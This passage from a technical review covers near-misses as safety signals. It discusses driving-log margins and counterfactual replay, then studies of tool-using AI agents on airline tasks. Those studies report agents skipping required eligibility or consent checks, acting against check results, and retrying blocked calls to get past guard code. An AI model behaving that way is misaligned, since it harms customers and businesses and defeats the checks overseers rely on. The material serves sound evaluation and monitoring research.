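At the intersections, the estimated shape was negative both for conflicts between vehicles and for conflicts with kerbs and medians. For conflicts between vehicles, the average location was −1.89 s, the scale about 0.55 s and the shape −0.68. Without any adjustment for conditions or site, the curve with these values ends at a time-to-collision of about 1.1 s, so the crash probability is exactly zero. Any positive estimate must therefore come from the adjustments, and a developer who used such probabilities as labels would have to trust those adjustments a great deal.

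Anis and colleagues warn against reading the results as predictions of actual crashes. Their dataset also over-represents busy and unusual moments relative to routine driving, so the estimates are conditional on such moments. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier application to Waymo's data, used 20 s blocks, so its probabilities per block aren't directly comparable with those for 11 s blocks.

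Checking the extrapolation requires data that include real collisions. In *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018) used data from a driving simulator, where 100 volunteers completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres on two-lane roads and had nine head-on collisions. They fitted the model only to the 463 manoeuvres that ended without a collision but with less than 1.5 s to the oncoming vehicle. The model's estimate of the probability of a head-on collision was about 2.0%, and the observed rate was 9 in 472, or 1.9%. This agreement is encouraging, but nine collisions are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95% interval around the observed rate runs from 0.7% to 3.1%, so an estimate half as large or 50% larger would also have fallen within it.

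### How close was the point of no return?

All these margins measure how near the agent came to contact. A margin based on reachability measures how near it came to a state from which no action could have avoided contact. One way to write it is

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [min over future times of ℓ(*s*ₜ)],

where ℓ is the distance to failure and becomes negative once failure has occurred. *V*(*s*) is the closest the agent will come to failure if it acts as well as possible from state *s* onwards. If *V*(*s*) is negative, it is already too late.

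For a car braking in a straight line towards a stationary object, *V* is the gap minus the shortest possible stopping distance. Suppose neither car can brake harder than 7 m/s². In the braking scene, *V* is 1.9 m when the brakes come on, which leaves 0.13 s before a collision becomes unavoidable. In the gentle stop, the car has 2.1 s left when it starts braking and never less than 1.0 s. The gentle stop looked somewhat safer than the late one when measured by time-to-collision, but its smallest margin of 1.0 s is nearly eight times the late stop's 0.13 s.

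The reachability margin also stays constant while the car brakes as hard as it can. It shrinks when the car responds late, so a developer can use it to blame the late response rather than the hard braking, as they would want to.

To calculate *V*, however, a developer needs much more than a gap and a speed:

- **The limits of the vehicle.** On a slightly more slippery road, *V* would have been negative by the time the brakes came on. The log may not record the grip of the road or the weight of the load.
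- **What everyone else might do.** If we allow other drivers to do their worst, almost every moment on a two-way road is unsafe, because an oncoming car could swerve across the line. If we assume that they hold their course, the margin will be too generous whenever they don't.
- **All the ways out.** The car might have been able to steer around the obstacle, so a calculation based on braking alone can declare a crash unavoidable when it wasn't.
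- **Computing power.** Anis and colleagues describe a pair of vehicles with eight numbers: two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. A grid with 50 values for each number would have about 39 trillion cells, and a third vehicle would multiply that by more than six million.

Warner and colleagues approximated the point of no return as a required deceleration above 7.0 m/s², given the truck's brakes. The truck crossed this threshold in four of the nine collisions. They attributed the other five to the truck's planning software, since the brakes could have prevented the crash. *V* assumes the best possible action, so even when its value is comfortable, the agent may not take that action. On average, the truck crossed the 7.0 m/s² threshold only 0.23 s before impact, compared with 2.24 s for the 1.5 s cut-off.

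### Do near-crashes stand in for crashes?

Searching for small safety margins is useful only if the events it finds are related to real crashes. Much of the evidence on this relationship comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving in about a hundred instrumented cars in the United States. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) used its data in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* to examine whether researchers could add near-crashes to the few crashes on record when estimating how much a factor such as inattention raises crash risk.

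Guo and colleagues found a strong relationship between how often contributing factors appeared in crashes and how often they appeared in near-crashes. However, estimates of risk from the combined data were consistently too low. For example, suppose the driver is inattentive in 60% of crashes, 40% of near-crashes and 20% of ordinary driving. Measured on crashes alone, inattention multiplies the odds of an event by 6. With ten near-crashes for every crash, the combined data give a factor of about 2.9. Inattention is still associated with higher odds, and the larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the factor is less than half of the one for crashes alone. Guo and colleagues concluded that near-crashes are worth using when a study has too few crashes, partly because the bias was consistently in one direction.

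The main objection is that crashes and near-crashes may have different causes. In every near-crash, something prevented the crash, often a driver who looked up and braked. A collection of near-crashes will therefore contain too many alert drivers and too few who never saw the danger. A later analysis of the 100-Car data used extreme value theory to test for this bias. It found a severe mismatch between crashes in which the car hit the vehicle in front and near-crashes in which it almost did. Surprisingly, it concluded that the recorded crashes of this type had little relevance to improving safety. That may be because a low-speed bump counts as a crash while a narrow escape at high speed does not.

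Severity could explain part of the disagreement. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* compares near-crashes of different severity with crashes and normal driving, and supports using those of high and moderate severity as surrogates for crashes. This favours a fairly strict cut-off. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also probably varies with the situation. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* models this ratio as a function of the circumstances and reports reasonable agreement with observed crashes, but it uses only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

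Near-crashes seem reliable for identifying which hazards deserve attention but poor for judging how much each one matters. All of this evidence concerns human drivers, so it is uncertain how well it applies to learned agents. A driver who looks up late usually brakes, whereas an agent that fails to detect an object may not react at all. Luck alone could therefore account for a larger share of an agent's near-misses, and they might resemble its crashes more closely than human near-misses resemble human crashes.

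### Passing close on purpose

A small margin can be deliberate. One driver may pass a row of parked cars in a narrow street with 30 cm to spare, slowly and in full control, and another may drift just as close to them while looking at a phone. If their speeds match, every margin calculated from that distance is the same for both drivers. Anis and colleagues had a similar problem with kerbs. A car turning slowly at a junction can appear to be heading for the kerb if one assumes that its steering won't change, so they removed routine low-speed turns from their data.

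In the simulator study by Cavadas and colleagues, 463 of the 1,287 completed overtaking manoeuvres (36%) ended with less than 1.5 s to the oncoming vehicle. Margins that small were normal for these drivers, many of whom had presumably accepted a tight gap knowingly, but about one in fifty manoeuvres in that range ended in a head-on collision. Deliberate close passing isn't necessarily safe, so labelling it as dangerous may be correct about the risk even if the driver made no mistake.

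The consistency of an agent's margins helps to tell skilled close passing from recklessness. Under the Gumbel formula, an agent with a location of −1 s and a scale of 0.2 s has the same estimated crash probability, about 0.7% per block, as one with a location of −2 s and a scale of 0.4 s. The first agent's typical worst margin is half as large but also varies half as much. A fixed cut-off would flag the first agent far more often, even though the estimated risk is equal.

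Evasive action, such as sudden braking, is another clue. Abdel-Aty and colleagues report that several studies combine it with margins to identify conflicts. Requiring evasive action would remove many false alarms, because a planned close pass would involve none. It would also remove the cases in which the agent never noticed the danger and escaped by luck, which are among the most valuable to find. For learned agents, the planned path may be a better clue, and many driving systems record it. If an agent planned to leave a metre but left 30 cm, something went wrong. If it planned to leave 30 cm, the pass was deliberate, and the developer can judge whether that plan was acceptable.

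## Can replaying a logged event show what might have happened?

A safety margin measures how close an agent came to harm in the logged event. Counterfactual replay reruns that event in a simulator with one thing changed to estimate what would have happened.

### Infer, change, run forward

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, describe a world that changes step by step according to a function. With *u* for the hidden circumstances, it is

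*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *u*ₜ),

where *s* is the state, *a* is the agent's action, and *u* is everything else that affects the result, such as the grip of the road or whether another driver is paying attention. The function *f* leaves nothing to chance: given *s*, *a* and *u*, only one next state is possible. A counterfactual then takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called abduction, action and prediction:

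1. Infer the hidden circumstances from the log.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action.
3. Run the event forward under the same hidden circumstances and see how it ends.

Without the first step, this would be an ordinary simulation. In the braking scene, where the car responds late and stops 1.9 m short, the log shows the car slowing at 7 m/s², so the road must have had enough grip for that. An ordinary simulation of the same street might make the road wet, but a counterfactual about a slower response has to keep it dry, or it would describe a different event.

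### How Waymo replayed takeovers in 2020

The best-documented use of replay on a large driving log comes from Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined a year of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, they wanted to know whether the car would otherwise have hit something. Their procedure had four steps:

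1. Restart the driving software from the moment of the takeover, using the car's position, speed and acceleration at that moment and the recorded sensor data.
2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded motion with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid collisions, and check again.
4. If there is still contact, grade its severity using the impact speed, the angle and what the car hit.

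Waymo's replays used the software version that was driving at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, but that would be partly because Waymo's engineers had already learned from these same takeovers.

The third step is needed because recorded road users can't react. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, with another vehicle behind it. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind it continues at full speed and hits it. A real driver would probably have slowed. A developer who turned this false collision into a safety label would teach the agent not to slow for pedestrians.

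Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, in 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 miles without. Over 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. That figure includes every time the car left automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety, so it doesn't mean the operators were overcautious.

Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated. Waymo would have missed those five if it had counted only real contacts. For the logged events in the earlier table, replay distinguishes rescues from needless interventions.

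Schwall and colleagues call these simulations "informative, but not definitive". Each one covers only a few seconds after the takeover, which limits how far it can drift from reality. But their model gives every driver a single fixed response to a given situation, so it leaves out the variation in real response times that can determine whether a collision happens. Some cases also required judgement, such as one in which another vehicle approached in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might have shown the other vehicle swerving and avoiding the collision.

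The procedure can also miss collisions, because it models other people's reactions only when the recorded paths overlap. Suppose an operator takes over and sounds the horn, and a pedestrian steps back. In a replay without the takeover, the pedestrian still steps back even though nobody sounded the horn. The paths don't overlap, so the replay ends with no contact.

Waymo no longer needs to rely on simulated contacts to the same extent. In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (2023), Favaro, Victor and colleagues, who work at Waymo, contrast the 2020 results with those from the company's first million driverless miles, which included 20 contacts, all of them real. They expect developers to depend on simulation and supervised driving before deployment, and more on observed events afterwards. Waymo now publishes crash rates for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and reports 95% fewer crashes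 causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are the company's own figures, but the crash data come from reports it must file with the US road-safety regulator.

Real crashes are better evidence than replay of how safe Waymo's cars are, but they don't replace it as a source of training labels. Favaro and colleagues say that Waymo also studies minor events that might have been serious in different circumstances.

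### Choosing what to change in a near-miss

Waymo's replays all began with a takeover, so the obvious change was to remove it. A near-miss has no takeover, and re-running the braking scene unchanged would only show the car stopping 1.9 m short again, so the analyst has to choose what to vary. A sensible choice depends on what prevented the harm. If the obstacle happened to pull away in time, the analyst can make it stay. If a separate emergency-braking system stopped the car, the analyst can switch that system off. If the agent recovered from its own late response, as in the braking scene, the analyst can make the response even later.

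The car responded after 0.8 s with 0.13 s to spare, so any response slower than 0.93 s means a collision. If response times follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(collision) = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ),

where *T* is the latest safe response and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose the mean is 0.8 s, the value in the log. A standard deviation of 0.15 s then gives a 20% chance of a collision, and one of 0.30 s gives 33%. The table adds some other reasonable assumptions.

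| What varies | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.8 s | 0.15 s | 20% |
| Response time | 0.8 s | 0.30 s | 33% |
| Response time | 0.6 s | 0.15 s | 1.4% |
| Response time | 1.0 s | 0.15 s | 68% |
| Braking | 7 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 7% |

The replay therefore gives a soft label that depends on the analyst's assumptions. The assumed mean response time matters even more than the spread. Using a mean of 0.8 s treats the logged response as typical of the agent. If the agent usually responds in 0.6 s, the logged response was unusually slow and an even slower one is unlikely. If it usually takes 1.0 s, the car stopped in time only because the response was unusually fast.

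The assumptions affect the chance of a serious crash more than the chance of any collision. With a mean of 0.8 s, doubling the standard deviation from 0.15 s to 0.30 s raises the chance of hitting the vehicle at more than 5 m/s from about 5% to about 20%. The same change multiplies the chance of any collision by 1.7.

A developer can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The agent's responses to other obstacles in the log give a mean and spread for its response time. The developer can also run the driving software on the same scene many times, with small errors added to the sensor data, and time each response. Nobody can do this with a human driver, who would remember the scene. The developer still has to choose realistic sensor errors, so some uncertainty remains.

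An analyst might instead store the smallest change that causes harm, here an extra delay of 0.13 s. This requires no assumption about how response times vary, but different kinds of change aren't directly comparable. For example, the car would also have hit the vehicle if it had braked at less than 6.25 m/s². Whether losing 0.75 m/s² of braking is a smaller change than losing 0.13 s depends on how often each happens, so the analyst would still have to estimate probabilities to compare them.

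### Letting the agent respond

A replay can mislead if it changes the agent's timing but leaves the rest of its behaviour as recorded. In the gentle stop described earlier, a car starts 60 m from the vehicle, brakes at 2.44 m/s² and also stops 1.9 m short. If it responds 0.13 s later and still brakes at 2.44 m/s², it hits the vehicle. Under the same assumption, if response times average 0.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.15 s, its chance of a collision would be 20%, the same as for the car that braked late and hard.

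In reality, the gentle driver would brake harder. At 7 m/s², a response after 2.9 s would still be soon enough, and the chance of a slower one is practically zero. The analyst therefore has to rerun the agent's policy from the changed state, as Waymo did, rather than shift the recorded braking in time.

In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of replay to simulated motorway drives. Their driving agent is a language model that chooses whether to change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. If a drive ends without a collision, they pick the moment of highest estimated risk. Starting from a saved copy of that moment, they try each available action under four traffic conditions, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently. After the first action, one of two simple driving policies takes over, and each test lasts 4 s in total.

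They call an action recoverable if at least one of the two policies avoids a collision in every traffic condition, dangerous if neither policy can avoid one in at least half of the conditions, and uncertain otherwise. These labels apply to individual actions rather than to a whole stretch of driving. When the brakes come on in the braking scene, braking would probably count as recoverable and carrying on at full speed as dangerous. The hard braking would thus not be penalized for the late response.

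The agent uses these labels as a memory, and its underlying model doesn't change. When the researchers replaced the replay-based advice with the language model's own reflections, the share of drives completed without a collision fell from 83.3% to 78.9%. With 90 drives in each group, as in the main experiment, the difference is four drives. This is consistent with replay adding something to the log, but chance could easily explain it. The tests also had the advantage of an exact copy of the simulated world, including facts that a road log would leave out.

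Vaskov and colleagues suggest deciding when to blame the agent by comparing it with a default safe policy, such as braking, under the same hidden circumstances. They define harm as the amount by which the agent does worse, so it gets no penalty for a crash that the default policy couldn't have avoided either. But this measure gives zero if it is applied only to what actually happened in a near-miss, because the agent didn't hit anything. The analyst would have to run the agent and the default policy through the same set of changed conditions and compare how often each one crashes.

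### How accurate are the replays?

*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) examined what happens when a self-driving car departs from its recorded path. It reports many collisions when the other road users repeat their recorded motion, and far fewer when learned models control them. This fits Waymo's example of the following car. The study also found that models that imitate recorded traffic more closely don't always react better, so a developer can't validate a model for replay just by checking that it reproduces the log.

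Making other vehicles reactive can also raise the number of collisions. *REINS* (2026) tested driving software on recorded highway traffic, then let vehicles within 50 m of the car respond to it using a standard car-following formula. The collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for the paper's own system and from 12.78% to 15.36% for its strongest competitor. This may be because a vehicle that brakes or hesitates in response to the car can get in its way. Unreactive replay therefore doesn't always overstate danger, so developers can't correct for it simply by discounting the results.

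The choice of driver model can determine whether a simulation produces any collisions. An experiment in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another, copied the scene at a chosen moment and made the leading car brake in the copy. In a pilot run with the default settings of a common driver model, the cars never collided, because the model keeps very large gaps. The researchers then sampled drivers ranging from timid to aggressive and ran 4,200 of these copies. A developer who labeled such near-misses using the default settings would conclude that none was dangerous.

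Simulators can also disagree with each other. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a detailed, slow simulator with a simpler, faster one on generated test scenarios for two automated driving systems. The simulators agreed on whether the system passed or failed in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. Most of that agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators, which is less than a tenth of those that failed in at least one. When the simulators disagreed, the detailed one produced the failure more often than the simpler one did.

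These results are a warning for anyone replaying near-misses, because near-misses are by definition close to the line between passing and failing. The detailed simulator may be wrong, since neither result comes from a real road. But a developer who can run only the simpler simulator on millions of logged segments should expect it to miss dangerous cases, and could use the slower, detailed one on segments where a small change might alter the result.

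### When the data cannot settle the answer

Better simulators would not remove all uncertainty. Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that two models can predict the results of every action equally well and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

Their example has four outcomes and two actions. In a driving version, the actions are a prompt response and a late one. Suppose we know from unlimited data how often each outcome follows each action.

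| Outcome | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 25% | 0% |
| Narrow gap | 25% | 25% |
| Light contact | 30% | 25% |
| Serious crash | 20% | 50% |

The log shows a prompt response and a narrow gap. What would have happened if the response had been late?

Both models represent the hidden circumstances by a random number *u* between 0 and 1. Each outcome occupies a slice of that range as wide as its probability. In model A, the slices follow the order of the table. With a prompt response, a narrow gap occupies the slice from 0.25 to 0.5, so *u* must lie there. With a late response, a narrow gap occupies 0 to 0.25, light contact 0.25 to 0.5 and a serious crash the rest, so the same *u* gives light contact.

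Model B swaps the last two outcomes. A narrow gap after a prompt response still means that *u* lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but after a late response, every *u* from 0.25 to 0.75 gives a serious crash. For the same event, a late response is therefore certain to cause light contact under model A and a serious crash under model B, yet both models reproduce every percentage in the table. We couldn't determine which model is right by collecting more driving data, because nobody can observe the same moment with both a prompt and a late response.

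Getting an answer requires an added assumption. When there are only two outcomes, a common choice is monotonicity, which says that an action that makes crashes more likely overall never prevents a crash that would otherwise have happened. Oberst and Sontag propose a version for more than two outcomes, called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, changing the action can turn the observed outcome into another only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the example, the chance of a narrow gap stays the same and the chance of light contact falls, so the narrow gap can't turn into light contact. Counterfactual stability therefore rules out model A but not model B.

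Oberst and Sontag also construct a model that always satisfies this condition. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. For the counterfactual, it keeps random numbers consistent with the logged outcome and changes only the probabilities. In the example, the model gives a 77% chance that the gap would still have been narrow and a 23% chance of a serious crash. This is more plausible than certainty either way, but it relies on an assumption that data can't test.

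This problem is less serious for the physical parts of a driving replay, where the guesswork is mostly about how other people would have behaved. Once we fix the response time, the grip and the position of a stationary obstacle, mechanics determines where the car stops. Monotonicity is also easy to accept with a stationary obstacle, since braking later can't help. It becomes doubtful when other people are involved, because a late response might save the car if the vehicle ahead is about to pull away and the driver behind isn't paying attention.

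### A replay that was wrong about patients

Missing information can do more damage than the choice between models that fit the data. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with simulated patients being treated for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They generated 1,000 treatment records using a policy with full information about each patient. They deleted glucose levels and diabetes status from the records and trained a new treatment policy on what was left.

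The new policy was actually much worse than the original, but it looked better under two standard methods of evaluating a policy from old records and in the counterfactual replays. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the replays, would most likely have lived under the new policy.

The researchers then looked at an individual case in which the new policy would have stopped treating a patient whose glucose was dangerously low. Because the model had no glucose readings, it had learned that patients whose other vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. The mistake did not show up in averages over all patients, but it was visible in a single replay viewed alongside the full record.

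A driving log that omits road grip could cause the same kind of error. If most of the recorded driving was on dry roads, a replay model would learn that late braking usually ends well, and would label near-misses in the rain as less dangerous than they were. A possible safeguard is to use replay as Oberst and Sontag do, to choose surprising cases for an expert to examine, ideally with information the model didn't have, instead of accepting its results directly.

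### Learning from crashes that did not happen

Despite these limits, there is a good statistical argument for using replayed near-misses. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that crash prediction must learn from what did not happen, because serious crashes are too rare to learn from alone. The United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. The paper proposes adding near-misses to the training data whenever a model's estimated probability of a crash exceeds a threshold. More informative examples would make the resulting estimates less sensitive to chance.

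They also criticise simulators that vary each physical condition independently. In the braking scene, responding after 0.88 s and braking at 7 m/s² would avoid a collision, and so would responding after 0.8 s and braking at 6.5 m/s². Responding after 0.88 s and braking at 6.5 m/s² would cause a collision at about 2.6 m/s. Rain can delay the response by obscuring the view and weaken the braking by making the road slippery. A simulator that draws response time and braking independently will combine slow responses with weak braking too rarely, so its labels for near-misses in bad weather will be too low.

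The proposal's benefit depends on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. Suppose a log contains 10 crashes and 1,000 near-misses. A crash rate based on 10 events has a random error of about 32%. If replay gives the near-misses an average crash probability of 1%, the expected number of crashes is also 10, but the random error from counting near-misses is only about 3%. If the true average is 2%, however, the estimate is half the true value, and collecting more near-misses won't correct it.

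Using a model to select the near-misses is also somewhat circular. A model that doesn't recognise a certain danger will give it a low crash probability, so those cases will fall below the threshold and never enter the training data. Li and colleagues propose checking simulations against records of real crashes, which could expose such gaps, but a new agent that has hardly crashed would have few records to check against.

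## How are close calls found in the logs of agents that use software tools?

When an agent answers an airline's customers and changes their bookings, its log contains the conversation, every call the agent made to the airline's software, and what each call returned, but no distances or speeds.

Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research developed a way to search such logs for required checks that the agent skipped. In their booking example, the agent takes the customer's word that the reservation was made that morning. The airline gives refunds within 24 hours of booking, so if the booking had been a week old, the same conversation could have ended in a refund the customer wasn't owed.

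Standard tests count this run as a success because they compare the final database with the correct one. A language model that judges only the agent's final answer has the same limitation. The fault types in *trajectory-judge* (2026) include a skipped precondition, such as refunding a customer without confirming eligibility, but the outcome-only judge's input doesn't include the agent's steps.

### Searching for the missing lookup

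A mutating tool call is a call to software that changes stored data, such as cancelling a booking. A read-only call just fetches information. Guard code is a program that checks a mutating call against the written policy before the call runs. For the 24-hour rule, it fetches the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time. An earlier system called ToolGuard uses language models to write this code from the airline's policy document and blocks forbidden calls as they happen. Rabinovich and colleagues run the same code on finished logs:

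1. Find a mutating tool call in the log, such as the cancellation.
2. Run the guard code for that tool with the arguments the agent used.
3. Note which read-only calls the guard code makes.
4. Search the log before the mutating call for the same lookups, or for others that return the same information.
5. If a lookup and all its equivalents are missing, and the run still ended correctly, mark a near-miss.

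The fourth step is the hardest because an agent can get the same information in different ways. To find out whether a flight is available, for example, it can request the flight's status or search for all available flights on the route. The researchers tried two ways of looking for the information in the logs. In one, a language model read each log. In the other, language models wrote a search program once, which then ran on every log.

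To test these methods, one of the researchers annotated about 400 runs by hand, half from each of two agents. About 7% of each agent's runs were near-misses. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotations perfectly. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but around 60% of its flags were false alarms, because it failed to detect lookups that were in the log. A developer using that program would have estimated the near-miss rate at 17% to 20%.

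The perfect score is less certain than it looks. It rests on only about 28 near-misses (7% of 400 runs), and a program that overlooks one in ten would still find all 28 about 5% of the time. The researchers also picked the best method using the same runs they scored it on, and a single annotator decided what counted as correct.

The main experiment used 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Six language models each attempted every task four times, with another language model playing the customer. Depending on the model, near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs that contained a mutating call. That is only 8 to 17 runs per model, too few to rank the models. GPT-5 chat had the highest near-miss rate even though it openly broke the policy least often, so counting violations may not show which agents are getting lucky.

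The range probably understates the share of successes that depended on luck, because the denominator seems to include failed runs. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, made mutating calls in 144 runs but reached the correct final state in only about 78. Its near-miss rate would be at least 15% of successes, rather than 8%.

Most of the near-misses occurred when the agent changed a customer's flights, often without checking that the new flight was available. In other cases, the agent relied on the payment method in the original reservation without checking that it was still valid.

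### When is a skipped check dangerous?

Other studies of similar tests report much higher numbers because they count more kinds of fault. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found that 27% to 78% of reported successes contained a hidden violation, depending on the model and the type of task. It counted cases in which the agent misinformed the customer, and it used GPT-5 as the judge. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of one agent's 58 runs with a perfect score contained at least one breach of procedure. The agent's most common breach, 449 of 723, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It's hard to name a small change that would make this harmful, so few of these cases would be near-misses in the strict sense.

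Even skipping the booking lookup isn't always dangerous. The airline also permits cancellation if it cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. A business-class customer who lied about the booking date would have been entitled to cancel anyway. Searching the logs can show that the agent didn't know whether the cancellation was permitted, but someone still has to check whether a false claim would have made the cancellation wrong.

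Whether a false claim leads to harm also depends on the tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes permissive tools, which carry out any well-formed call, from self-enforcing tools, which check the policy themselves. In the airline tasks, the cancellation tool is permissive and cancels a booking even if the rules forbid it. In the retail tasks, the corresponding tool checks that an order is still pending and otherwise returns an error without changing anything. If an agent skips a lookup before calling a self-enforcing tool, a false claim leads to an error message instead of a wrongful refund.

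Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of a small model's failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. A developer can check whether a tool blocks forbidden calls by sending it some on a copy of the database. If the tool accepts them, building the rule into it may work better than training the agent to be careful.

### Where the search goes wrong

Guard code can implement the policy incorrectly. Reddy and colleagues wrote several small checks of this kind and compared each blocked call with a reference solution. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check was right only 2 times out of 42. A near-miss search based on faulty guard code could check for lookups that the policy doesn't require, or fail to check for ones that it does.

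Code written by a language model can have similar faults. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) audited checklists that GPT-5.4 generated from the same airline policy. The checklists captured 34 of the policy's 43 rules exactly and eight partly, but omitted a ban on changing cabin class after the customer has flown any part of the trip. These checklists were meant for a language model to read, but the same omission in guard code would hide every near-miss involving that rule.

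Guard code also can't check many of the rules. Kang and colleagues classify 19 of the 43 as depending at least partly on what the agent and customer said to each other, such as whether the customer confirmed the details. ToolGuard's code doesn't read the conversation, and Rabinovich and colleagues left confirmation rules out of their study, so their 8% to 17% doesn't include near-misses of this type.

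The search may also be too lenient about what counts as a lookup. Under its instructions, an earlier result counts even if it contains only part of the required information, so an agent that had seen a flight's route but not its status might pass. A lookup in the log also doesn't prove that the agent used the result. In many of the failures described in *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long rulebooks, the agent ran the required check and then acted against the result. If the result is favourable, an agent that ignores it looks the same in the log as one that uses it.

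Correct detections can also be counted as mistakes when a detector's accuracy is checked. One of Reddy and colleagues' checks, which is close to the IBM test, blocks any change to a record that the agent hasn't read. They counted 20 of its 90 blocks as mistakes because the reference solution made the same change. But making the right change without reading the record may be a near-miss, so some of those 20 blocks could have been correct.

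### Blocking can raise the near-miss rate

Kang and colleagues tested whether guard code, which can stop forbidden calls as they happen, also makes agents more careful. They used 26 airline tasks that required a change to the database, with four attempts at each. They compared agents with no guard, agents with ToolGuard, and agents with their own system, PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the whole conversation before approving a mutating call. The table gives the share of completed mutating calls that agents made after skipping a lookup.

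| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

These figures count calls rather than runs and include runs that ended incorrectly, so we can't compare them directly with IBM's 8% to 17%. Within the table, though, ToolGuard raised the rate for all three agents.

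Kang and colleagues think this happened because blocked agents changed the details of the call and tried again, still without looking anything up. ToolGuard's code fetches the facts it needs but doesn't pass them on to the agent. PolicyGuard instead shows the agent which step is missing. It lowered the rate for all three agents, although the researchers were evaluating their own system.

The rate could also rise without any increase in near-misses, because blocked calls drop out of the total. Suppose 15 of 100 completed calls follow a skipped lookup. If the guard wrongly blocks 50 of the other 85, then 15 of the remaining 50 calls are near-misses, and the rate doubles to 30%. This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ToolGuard, the number of tasks it completed on all four attempts fell from 13 to 5, which suggests that the guard stopped many legitimate changes.

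A skipped lookup is less dangerous while a guard is running, because the guard would probably stop the call if the customer's claim were false. The danger returns if the developer removes the guard, or trains another agent on these logs and deploys it without one.

### Did the customer agree?

The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It is often unclear from a log whether this happened.

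In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the airline, retail and telecom rules of τ²-bench in Lean, a programming language used for machine-checked proofs. They ran five models on 278 tasks each without a guard, then checked the 1,390 logs against these rules. At least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of the runs, had changed data. Of these, 17 broke a rule about the order of events, such as the requirement to read a record before changing it.

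The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check consent from the logs. Their rules require the customer to approve one specific action with all its details, while a log of an ordinary conversation contains only text. If an agent describes two possible flights and the customer replies "fine, do that", it is unclear which flight the customer approved.

When the guard was active, it could request confirmation on a separate screen, and it stopped 338 changes because the customer hadn't confirmed them. The check of the unguarded logs found only 13 authorization failures of any type. We can't subtract one number from the other because the guarded and unguarded runs differed in other ways, but missing consent is clearly too common to ignore. The 338 is itself uncertain, because a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

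A developer can avoid this problem in future by storing what the agent showed the customer and which action the customer approved. Reading old logs more carefully won't fully solve it. In logs without these records, a step with no evidence of consent should count as "unknown" rather than as a near-miss or a safe step.

### Making the customer's claim false

A developer can use counterfactual replay to test a skipped lookup. For the cancellation, the developer restores a saved copy of the database and the conversation, then moves the booking date back by a week. They also make sure that nothing else, such as a business-class ticket, would permit the cancellation.

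We can work out what the agent would have done in this conversation if the booking had been a week old, without rerunning the agent. It never saw the booking date, so every message and tool result before the cancellation would have been the same. Given the same random choices, it would still have tried to cancel. The developer only needs to send the cancellation to the altered database and see whether the tool accepts it. This conclusion is stronger than the one from replaying the braking car, where the chance of a collision depended on assumptions about response times.

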